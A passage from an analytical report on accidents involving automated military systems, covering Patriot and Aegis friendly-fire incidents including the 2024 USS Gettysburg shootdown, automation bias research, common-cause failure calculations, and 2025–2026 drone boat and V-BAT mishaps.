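Hawley traces the problem to the use of the Patriot's automatic mode in a different setting from the one it was developed for. The mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot operates lower down, where radar tracks are more numerous and ambiguous. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance was not to use automatic mode. Later upgrades enabled the Patriot to engage ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to handle each step, and after the 1991 war the Army came to rely on automatic operation. The Army also reduced crews' experience and training, and its own investigators criticised the training for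 emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking.

Hawley had warned of such failures in an unpublished paper in 1992. He recalls that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. He says his field can predict the kinds of error a system will produce, but not when or how often they will occur. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with a person at the controls.

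Experiments give mixed evidence that people generally trust machines too much. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this automation bias and four without. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four without such evidence all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work.

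In May 2025, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point to take part in an experiment, and 236 (44.6 per cent) completed it. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers could therefore measure both excessive trust in the algorithm and unwarranted rejection of it. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries, drawn from 9,000 adults who had done the same task for Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

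The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military education may have helped, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have differed from the public before they arrived. They earned a little course credit for completing the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. It did not test vigilance over many hours and could not reproduce a night shift in a war zone.

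These results make the Army's training a more convincing explanation for the 2003 shootdowns than a universal human weakness. Patriot operators were specialists doing their own job with lives at stake, and the surveyed studies found little or no automation bias under those conditions. But the Army had taught them to trust the software, and experience could reinforce that lesson, since a crew that has just seen its battery engage a real missile has good reason to believe the next alarm. The West Point researchers cite earlier work in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

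### How the Navy uses Aegis

The U.S. Navy's Aegis is a shipboard combat system that, like the Patriot, tracks and engages aircraft and missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds a bias towards the system in the Army's use of the Patriot and towards the human in the Navy's use of Aegis. It attributes the difference to training, doctrine, certification and operating procedures, which can lead two services to use similar technology in very different ways.

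A related reason for the Army's difficulties, according to Hawley, is that its routine personnel practices move Patriot operators out of hands-on roles before they become truly proficient. He counts nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks among high-reliability organisations, but not Patriot units. Relying on human judgment as the Navy does would therefore be risky in a Patriot battery unless the Army kept its crews in place longer.

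The Navy's approach has failed in a different way. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to the West Point study, the combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Researchers call this tendency to reject sound machine advice "algorithm aversion." *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter in 2024.

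The Army's policy was dangerous when the software was wrong, and the Navy's was dangerous when the crew was wrong. Advice to trust the machine more, or less, is therefore incomplete, because a sensible policy depends on whether the software or the crew is more reliable for a particular kind of target under particular conditions. The comparison cannot establish which service is safer, because there were so few accidents and the equipment and surroundings were so different.

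After 2003, the Army added false alarms like those in Iraq to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers this an improvement but reports that training did not get much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also found that the Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

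### What less automation would have cost

Part of the case for automation comes from the same war. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed that all nine succeeded. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against large numbers of incoming missiles, because operators could be overwhelmed if they had to control each engagement closely.

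After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, withdrew their permission to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific authorisation for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often arrives before that can be given. Hawley says that the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. By luck, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for the batteries to stop, so the restriction did no harm.

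The argument for speed is weaker in the Tornado's case. The battery believed it was defending itself, so the main danger in waiting was to its own radar and crew. Brookings describes a proposal by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses for "tactical patience", in which a military system accepts more risk to itself while it confirms a threat. That risk is easier to accept when the system has no crew. A Patriot crew who waited could have been killed if the missile on the screen was real, and with only a radio relay to headquarters, they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them judge whether it was.

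The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, although it expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time. According to Brookings, the Army's air-defence manual about 17 years after the shootdowns allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. That rule protects a friendly aircraft only if the software classifies it as an aircraft. ZG710 appeared on the screen as an anti-radiation missile, so a battery following the later manual could still have engaged it automatically.

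## The cruiser Gettysburg and its own aircraft, 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18F jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed its target, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed by about 100 feet. The ship's crew was defending against missiles and concluded that the jets were missiles, though the ship's systems showed them only as unknown. A Patriot crew made the same mistake with a friendly jet over Kuwait during the 2003 Iraq war, but in that case the software had put a missile symbol on the screen.

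The Navy released its heavily redacted, 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, cohesion in the carrier's group of ships, and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary doesn't mention equipment, but the passages that journalists quoted from the investigation describe faults in almost every system that could have identified the jets.

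### The sequence of events

The Truman's strike group had come to protect shipping from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The times below are in UTC, and most come from Air Force Times. It was already 22 December local time in the Red Sea when the Gettysburg fired.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December | The Gettysburg joins the strike group in the Red Sea |
| 21 December, about 5 p.m. | The Truman launches its first strikes on Houthi targets |
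| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft share, is down |
| Evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to defence |
| Shortly before 11:25 p.m. | Jets return, a helicopter lands on the Gettysburg, and the cruiser's watch changes |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires two missiles, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
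| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

The strike group faced a real threat from the Houthis. It shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a U.S. official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Fabey writes in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group's ships and aircraft had spent several hours defending themselves.

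TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the shots. The first jet was equipped as a tanker and had just refuelled the second. Its crew saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. The second crew, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot switched on the afterburners and delayed ejecting for "one more second", and the missile's motor burned out before it reached them. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

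The shots came so close together that only an order given within seconds could have prevented the second. Investigators still thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The rest of the five-minute silence mattered mainly for the third aircraft. Some people did call for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored the calls or did not hear them.

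### What each source showed

A warship has several ways to recognise a friendly jet, and each had something wrong with it that night.

| Source | How it identifies a friendly jet | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | The jet answers a coded radio query | Intermittent faults, unknown to the watch on duty |
| Link 16 | The jet broadcasts its own position and identity | Repeated outages, and a fault affecting position messages |
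| The cruiser's SPY-1 radar | An unbroken track shows where the jet came from | Coverage reduced until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft | It watches the same airspace from above | Radar trouble |
| The flight plan | It shows who is still in the air and how they will return | Poorly understood aboard the cruiser |

The IFF equipment used Mode 5, which has more modern signal processing than the Mode 4 that performed badly in 2003. DOT&E wrote in 2014 that Aegis ships, Patriot batteries and Hawkeyes all use Mode 5 to help identify aircraft. On the Gettysburg, old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies failed to appear, and replies did not match the tracks from other sensors. Several sailors told investigators that these faults were frequent. Nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command, and the operators who had just come on watch did not know about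 them, according to The Washington Times (2025).

A missile never answers an IFF query, so the strength of a missing reply as evidence of a missile depends on how often the system misses replies from friendly jets. To use invented rates, if a working system misses one reply in 50, a missing reply is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, but only twice as likely if a fault makes the system miss every second reply. An operator who does not know about the fault can therefore mistake very weak evidence for strong evidence.

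Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when the Gettysburg fired, so the evening's long outage cannot by itself explain the mistake. Investigators also listed a problem with the messages in which each aircraft reports its position and identity, and some kinds of message can fail to get through even when the connection is working.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a cruiser routinely shuts down much of its radar when a helicopter takes off or lands, to avoid harming the helicopter. He writes that at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the Gettysburg did this. When the radar picked the jet up again, an operator labelled it an incoming missile. If Eyer is right, the ship had identified the jet correctly and then lost that identification when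 it lost the track. Eyer wrote months before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so the details of his account are less certain than his general explanation of how a cruiser works.

The Hawkeye might have covered the gap, but its radar was also malfunctioning. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. This false belief may have been the most damaging, because it ruled out the possibility that an object still flying towards the carrier was friendly. A jet preparing to land descends towards the carrier, where an anti-ship missile would also be heading.

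### Backups that fail together

Each of these weaknesses is tolerable if the other sources work. A cruiser can reduce its radar coverage for a few minutes if IFF and Link 16 still mark friendly aircraft, and it can manage without IFF if it has an unbroken radar track and a reliable flight plan. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Because of that belief, the several sources that failed to mark the jets as friendly seemed to confirm one another.

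According to Eyer, the ship's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 IFF query before every shot and does not fire if it receives a valid reply. This safeguard protects a friendly aircraft only if the reply gets through. Eyer also says that during an attack the ships were supposed to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, a fault that prevents a friendly jet from being identified also makes it a target.

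Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition disables several safeguards at once. A simple calculation shows how much protection this takes away. Suppose each source fails to identify a friendly jet one time in ten. If the sources are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $0.1^n$. Now suppose that a shared cause disables every source 1 per cent of the time. To keep each source's total failure rate at one in ten, let it also fail separately with probability $q = 0.09/0.99 \approx 0.091$ when the shared cause is absent. The chance that all of them fail is then

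$$P_n = 0.01 + 0.99\,q^n$$

| Number of sources | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

With four sources, the shared cause makes complete failure about 100 times as likely. A fifth source would hardly help, because the shared cause keeps the chance of complete failure from falling below 1 per cent. Testing one source at a time would not reveal the problem, since each still works nine times in ten.

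It is unclear to what extent the Gettysburg's sources of information failed for the same technical reason. Eyer says that IFF replies, Link 16 position messages and electronic-warfare reports all passed through the same program, the command and decision part of the Aegis system, and tended to get stuck there. He writes that one operator identified the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report never got through. If he is right, three apparently separate sources depended on one piece of software. Navy officials have publicly confirmed a software fault that affected IFF, but not Eyer's wider account. The Hawkeye's radar trouble and the helicopter landing had nothing to do with that program.

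Sources can also fail together even when they share no parts. Suppose that on one night in ten the work is so hectic that each source fails 60 per cent of the time, and on other nights each fails about 4.4 per cent of the time. Each source still fails one time in ten overall, but all four fail together about 1.3 per cent of the time, 130 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. On the Gettysburg, the jets' return, the helicopter landing and the change of watch all came at the end of the same long battle. Tired crews, hurried handovers and overloaded radio circuits are most likely on the nights when a ship most needs its backups.

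### The crew and the captain's decision

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Months earlier, the Navy had cut a ten-day exercise with the group to two days because it was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea, on the American East Coast, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the ships never got the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The shortage thus left the crew knowing less about how the strike group operated.

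The Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence, yet it took no part in planning the strikes of 21 December. Its watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but it did not reach every unit, and the group's air-defence commander had not fully approved it. When commanders reassigned the strike jets to defence, the cruiser's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors with his concerns.

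People decided to fire, and the Navy found the captain's decision wrong. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, a form of automation bias. The Navy has a tradition of trusting people over the Aegis combat system, which contributed to the destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the Gettysburg's crew made the opposite mistake.

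Investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Eyer writes that people on the carrier knew the jet was friendly and that one of them said so on the air-defence circuit, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. He warns that blaming a captain can let the Navy avoid examining problems elsewhere. The investigators found that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him, and they did not place all the blame on him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency.

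### A software fault across the fleet

At the briefing on the investigation, a Navy official said the problem with sharing IFF information affected ships across the fleet and was "not just a cruiser issue." Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which can be true only if "mechanical" excludes faults in software and electronics.

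The shootdown happened despite a major upgrade to the ship. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that the Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included its air defences, and was the most advanced of them in service. A Business Insider article carried by Ubirata Online reports that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the cruiser work with other units, including in how it tracked and identified aircraft.

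Eyer describes how a crew can be left unaware of known software faults. Ship software always arrives with some, and the Navy's engineers decide which to fix before delivery and don't tell the ship about the rest. In his account, the Gettysburg's program was rushed and contained faults much more serious than usual. If so, the people who had to decide whether to fire would not have known about a risk that the engineers had accepted.

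More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting then, and the F/A-18F is the only friendly aircraft any of them is known to have shot down. This suggests that the IFF fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown, and supports the investigators' emphasis on training and communication. But few ships may have faced so many problems at once, so the record doesn't show that the fault was harmless.

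In December 2025, officials said the software repairs were still under way. In April 2026, the admiral in charge of the Navy's combat systems said the Navy could now correct software on deployed ships faster than ever, according to *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026). His main example was defence against drones, so it is unclear from his remarks whether every ship has the IFF correction.

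### Firing on friends and missing enemies

A captain who waits for certainty may let a missile hit the carrier. Let $p$ be the probability that an unknown object is hostile, $M$ the expected harm from letting a hostile object through, and $F$ the harm from shooting down a friend. If the only choice is between firing now and never firing, firing causes less expected harm when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

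If letting a missile through is 50 times as bad as destroying a friendly jet, firing is justified once the probability that the contact is a missile exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. If other defences would stop four missiles in five, $M$ falls to 10 times $F$, and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. These figures are invented, but when the harms are this unequal, a reasonable commander under attack might fire at something that is probably friendly. A general instruction to be more careful raises the threshold, which saves friendly aircraft but lets more missiles through. Only better information can reduce both errors.

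The formula leaves out the option of waiting a few seconds and asking. In the Gettysburg case, that option matters more than the exact threshold, because investigators found there was enough time and information to identify the jets. The captain's mistake was acting on a poor estimate when he could have gotten a better one.

The opposite error, mistaking an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, may have occurred at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan near the Syrian border. On 28 January 2024, a drone struck the base and killed three American soldiers. Officials first suggested that the defenders might have taken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Officials later told reporters that a military assessment had concluded the base never detected the drone, probably because it flew too low. In that case, a lower threshold for firing would have made no difference, because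 the defenders had no object to identify.

A month later, a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake during the Red Sea campaign. A malfunction in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching the drone, Ubirata Online reports. Counts of aircraft lost to friendly fire leave out many errors like this one.

People make the same mistake without a ship's combat system advising them. On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had mistakenly fired three missiles at them, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. The newspaper relied on people familiar with early findings, and Reuters could not independently confirm the report, according to the Greek news site Zougla's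 *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*.

Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. A former U.S. Air Force fighter pilot still found the shootdown "perplexing", because a pilot on air defence should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and because an F-15E looks little like an Iranian aircraft. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported on 24 September that Congressional Research Service figures list all three jets as lost to friendly fire. This classification does not explain why the pilot fired.

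If the Journal's account is correct, having a trained person in the cockpit did not prevent the error or stop it after the first shot. The three launches were probably not independent mistakes, since a pilot who wrongly decides that a formation is hostile has the same reason to fire at each aircraft in it. The case is weaker evidence about how people act without machines, because a fighter pilot depends on radar, IFF and instructions from the ground, and any of these may have misled him.

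## Drone boats and launch crews in US trials, 2024 to 2026

The friendly-fire cases happened in wartime, when crews had seconds or minutes to tell friend from enemy. American trials of uncrewed boats and aircraft have endangered people even though no enemy was present and no shots were fired. Most of them were support staff, such as a towboat captain, or members of the public nearby.

In August 2024, an autonomous boat being tested in Baltimore hit and destroyed a rowing boat. The autonomous boat's collision avoidance was off. The U.S. Coast Guard issued findings in January 2026.

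Test teams can have good reasons to turn off collision avoidance. An engineer measuring how well a boat holds its course, for example, doesn't want it to swerve for every buoy. But whoever is watching the boat then has to prevent collisions. At 20 knots a boat covers about 10 metres a second, so if an observer needs five seconds to notice an obstacle and send a stop command, the boat travels about 50 metres before it begins to slow.

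Bystanders on the water can't tell when a drone boat's collision avoidance is off. They may expect an approaching boat to have noticed them, and a rower, who usually sits facing backwards, may not see it at all. Running a boat with collision avoidance off is safe only if the water is empty or somebody can stop the boat in time.

### The boat under tow

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, putting the captain in the water. The Navy ended the test early and urgently asked the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol for help, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

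A towed craft that overtakes its towboat is dangerous even if the two never touch. The line normally pulls on the towboat from behind, the direction of pull a boat resists best. Once the towed craft draws level or moves ahead, the line can pull from the side and roll a small towboat over.

A spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the uncrewed boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy's statement does not confirm this.

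The Navy also declined to confirm the type of boat. Unnamed sources initially suggested it was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat built by BlackSea Technologies. Four people familiar with the accident later told Reuters it was a BlackSea vessel, according to an August 2025 Reuters report carried by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World.

Nobody meant to start the engine, whatever sent the command. The captain presumably thought of the towed boat as a passive load, but its control system could still receive and act on commands.

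### The collision off California

A month later, the Navy held another test off California to showcase the Pentagon's leading drone boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, TRT World reported. Neither boat had a crew, and no report mentions an injury.

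Reuters obtained video of the collision. According to The Maritime Executive, it shows a black boat approaching a drifting grey one at high speed, hitting a wave and riding up over the grey boat's foredeck. Judging by appearance, the magazine identified the grey boat as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's competitor Saronic, and the black one as a GARC. The name GARC-096 in the footage supports the second identification.

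The officials knew that the first boat had stalled, yet the second was still travelling at speed. The published accounts do not explain whether the second boat lacked correct information about the first, failed to act on that information, or missed an order to stop. They also do not specify whether software or a remote operator was steering it, since a GARC can work either way. After the impact it appeared to continue on its course, which suggests that the collision did not trigger an onboard command to stop, although the clip is too short to be sure.

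The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. The only explanation that covers both 2025 accidents comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of them. This person blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The claim is plausible given how the Navy assembles these boats, but no official finding confirms it.

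### Who is in command of the engine

One company builds the hull, engine and basic controls of a GARC. According to the US Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025), the Navy has separately designed and bought standard enclosures for its communications and computing equipment. Government teams and other companies develop the autonomy software, which plans routes and coordinates several boats. The Navy can therefore change the software without replacing the boat and run the same program on boats from competing builders.

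This arrangement also means that at least two programs record who is in command. The boat's controller records whose commands it will accept, and the autonomy software records whether it is in charge. If the two records differ, the boat can do something nobody intended even when each program follows its own rules correctly.

The table gives an invented example of how a towed boat could start its engine. The Navy has not published the real sequence.

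| Moment | Boat's own controller | Outside autonomy software | Towboat captain's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team loads a mission at the dock | Idle, will obey any valid command | Mission ready, no radio connection | The engine is off |
| The tow begins | Idle | Trying to connect | The engine is off |
| The radio connects | Accepts the software as commander | In command | The engine is off |
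| The software orders the first leg of the route | Engine running | Mission under way | The engine is off, until the boat surges forward |

No component in this sequence malfunctioned. The controller executed a valid command and the software started a mission that someone had ordered, but neither had any record of the towline.

A stalled boat can create the opposite mismatch. Its controller may detect a fault, leave autonomous mode and stop the engine, but the message reporting this may not get through. The software coordinating the group would then keep plotting the boat along its route. At a planned speed of 20 knots, the plotted position would be about 310 metres ahead of the true one after half a minute. A second boat routed 300 metres behind the plotted position would be heading almost straight for the stalled boat. The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran had a similar effect, making the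 computer look for a real missile in the wrong place.

Ordinary trials are poor at finding these mismatches. Suppose each of two programs can record one of three states: the remote operator is in command, the software is in command, or nobody is. There are then $3^2 = 9$ possible combinations, and the programs agree in only three. Including the captain's belief about who is in command raises the total to $3^3 = 27$, still with only three in which the captain and both programs agree. A demonstration that goes to plan spends nearly all its time in those three combinations. Some of the other 24 are harmless, but a team has to examine them to find out which.

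### What a safe default would be

One remedy is to let the engine run only while the controller holds a current permission from a single named commander. The permission expires after a few seconds unless the commander renews it. A new commander can take over only after the old one has released control and the controller has confirmed the change. After a restart, a lost connection or a conflict between commanders, the engine stays in neutral until somebody deliberately starts it.

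The expiry time $T$ limits how far a boat can travel under power after losing its commander. At speed $v$, the distance is $vT$. A boat moving at 30 knots, or about 15.4 metres a second, can travel about 31 metres with a two-second limit and about 460 metres with a 30-second limit.

Such a rule would not protect a towboat captain from a valid permission sent by mistake. To prevent that, the boat needs a physical switch that disconnects the engine and that no message can override. Electricians padlock a circuit breaker before working on the wires for the same reason. The person at risk should hold the key, because an operator on shore may not know when the tow has ended. The Navy said it was adding safety procedures after the June accident but did not describe them.

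Stopping the engine is the right default for a boat under tow, but it can create a hazard in traffic, as it did in July when a stalled boat became an obstacle. Boats operating as a group therefore also need a rule that when one stops reporting, the others slow down or keep well clear of the whole area where it might be.

These defaults are less attractive in war, because an enemy will try to jam the radio, and a boat that goes into neutral whenever it loses its link is easy to disable or capture. Designers therefore have good reason to let a combat boat keep running without a current permission. That setting is dangerous in a harbour, and a boat that passes every mission test with it could still be unsafe to tow home. The crew needs a reliable way to see which setting is active and to change it.

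### The V-BAT

The V-BAT, an uncrewed aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, has also endangered people working close to it. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (2026) reports that the drone partially severed a U.S. Navy official's fingers during a test. Its maker, Shield AI, responded with new landing gear and warning stickers near the propeller.

On 12 May 2026, the propeller of a V-BAT drone caught the hand of a Romanian Navy official during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas. It severed two of her fingers and fractured a third. She had two operations in New Orleans and moved to a military hospital in Maryland after her condition worsened.

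Romania's defence ministry confirmed these injuries. Shield AI said the accident resulted from "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect" but did not identify the violation. The ministry was still investigating and said it was too early to assign fault or judge whether anyone could have prevented the accident.

Even if the company is right, its explanation leaves open whether the boat needed more than a warning sticker. A sticker works only if a person sees it, remembers it and has a hand free to act on it, which is hard to guarantee on a moving deck. A guard around the propeller, or a device that stops it when somebody comes close, would protect even a person who breaks the rules. Either would add weight and could fail in other ways, so leaving it out doesn't by itself show negligence. But the second injury is a reason to doubt that warnings were enough.

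Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BAT drones in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on those crashes but said its customers had had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025. It added that such mishaps are common for this kind of drone and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019.

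These figures can all be true, because the company's fleet and its customers' aircraft are different groups. Test aircraft also run unproven software and are exposed to risks that a customer would avoid. But the total of 18,000 hours is not very reassuring. If it includes the company's own flights, and the company's fleet had flown all those hours in the 18 months, 50 crashes would mean one every 360 hours. The fleet must have flown fewer hours, so its real crash rate was higher. The customers' 10 mishaps can't be judged without knowing how many hours the customers flew.

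In July 2025, two employees flew a Cessna near a V-BAT drone to test whether it would detect and avoid other aircraft. The drone failed to detect the Cessna, and the employees had to steer away to avoid a possible collision, two people with knowledge of the flight told Reuters. One employee's young son was also on board. A test like this needs a second protection that works when detection fails, such as a fixed height difference between the two aircraft, so that safety does not ultimately depend on the alertness of the people on board, as it did here.

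Jacob Miller, a former product manager, has filed a whistleblower complaint and a lawsuit against Shield AI. He alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, altered data in its internal mishap reports, and told the Greek military that a manually piloted V-BAT was flying autonomously. Shield AI said the claims lack merit and that it would fight them. The allegation about the reports matters, if true, because the crews who stand beside these aircraft depend on such reports to learn how the aircraft fail.

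### Work beside the machine

An uncrewed combat boat or drone may be far from its own side during a mission. People come close to it before and after the mission to launch, tow, land or refuel it, or to find out why it has stopped. At those times the machine is often in an unusual state, such as half shut down, connected to a laptop, tied to another boat or restarting after a fault.

Handling the boat takes up little of a trial but carries much of the danger to people. Suppose a trial lasts eight hours and people are within reach of the boat for 20 minutes. Handling makes up about 4 per cent of the running time, so a reliability figure based on hours without a fault gives it very little weight. Yet nearly all the risk of injury to the team may fall within those 20 minutes.

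The Navy's published milestones mostly concern the mission. The US Navy says that one prototype boat passed assessments of its seakeeping and of its autonomy when operating alone, and that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then bought eight more for a project on coordinating different kinds of uncrewed vessel. Solo tests are weak evidence of what a boat will do when another one stalls ahead of it. The Navy did address handling in March 2025, when it demonstrated launches of several GARCs from ships under way, but a successful launch does not test what happens if a towed boat's engine starts.

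People who had no part in a drone boat's mission sometimes have to recover it. On 20 March 2026, an American-made AEGIR-W drone boat washed up on a beach in northern Turkey, where local people found it. Navy bomb-disposal specialists inspected it the next day and determined that it was still active and carrying a warhead, according to *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey* (Yaylali, 2026). The authorities had it towed about four kilometres out to sea and blew it up. It was the fifth stray drone boat found on Turkish shores since September 2025. A towing team in that position knows even less than the captain in California did, because it can't ask the operator whether the engine might start.

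### What the Navy did next

Officials immediately responded to the June 2025 accident with a safety stand-down, stopping all work to review safety. After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, two people told Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

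Four people also told Reuters that the Navy's procurement office for uncrewed vessels was under review after a series of setbacks. A Pentagon spokesperson defended the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". This defense has some merit, since trials are meant to expose faults, and The Maritime Executive points out that crewed boats regularly collide too. By August 2025, BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs, but without a count of their hours at sea, nobody can say whether they have accidents more often than crewed boats.

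By April 2026, the Navy had a new acquisition office for robotic systems. Its head, Rebecca Gassler, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque promised senators that uncrewed vessels would have proper crews, training and equipment support, and would go through the Navy's usual cycle of maintenance and certification. Their testimony, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026), did not mention the accidents. It also described a faster way to buy medium-sized vessels, in which a company that completes a demonstration at sea can receive production contracts without further competition. The testimony did not specify whether the demonstration includes towing, recovery and a deliberately induced fault, and its ability to catch handling hazards depends on that.

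Gassler and Trinque argued that an uncrewed vessel can take on more risk than a crewed ship. Their argument is sound for the mission itself, but it does not apply to the sailors who launch and retrieve the vessel.

In July 2026, American forces used three Corsairs to strike a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026). That month the Navy also confirmed the GARC's first live-fire exercise, whose target was the empty hulk of an old warship off Hawaii.

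## Uncrewed aircraft and trucks in supply work

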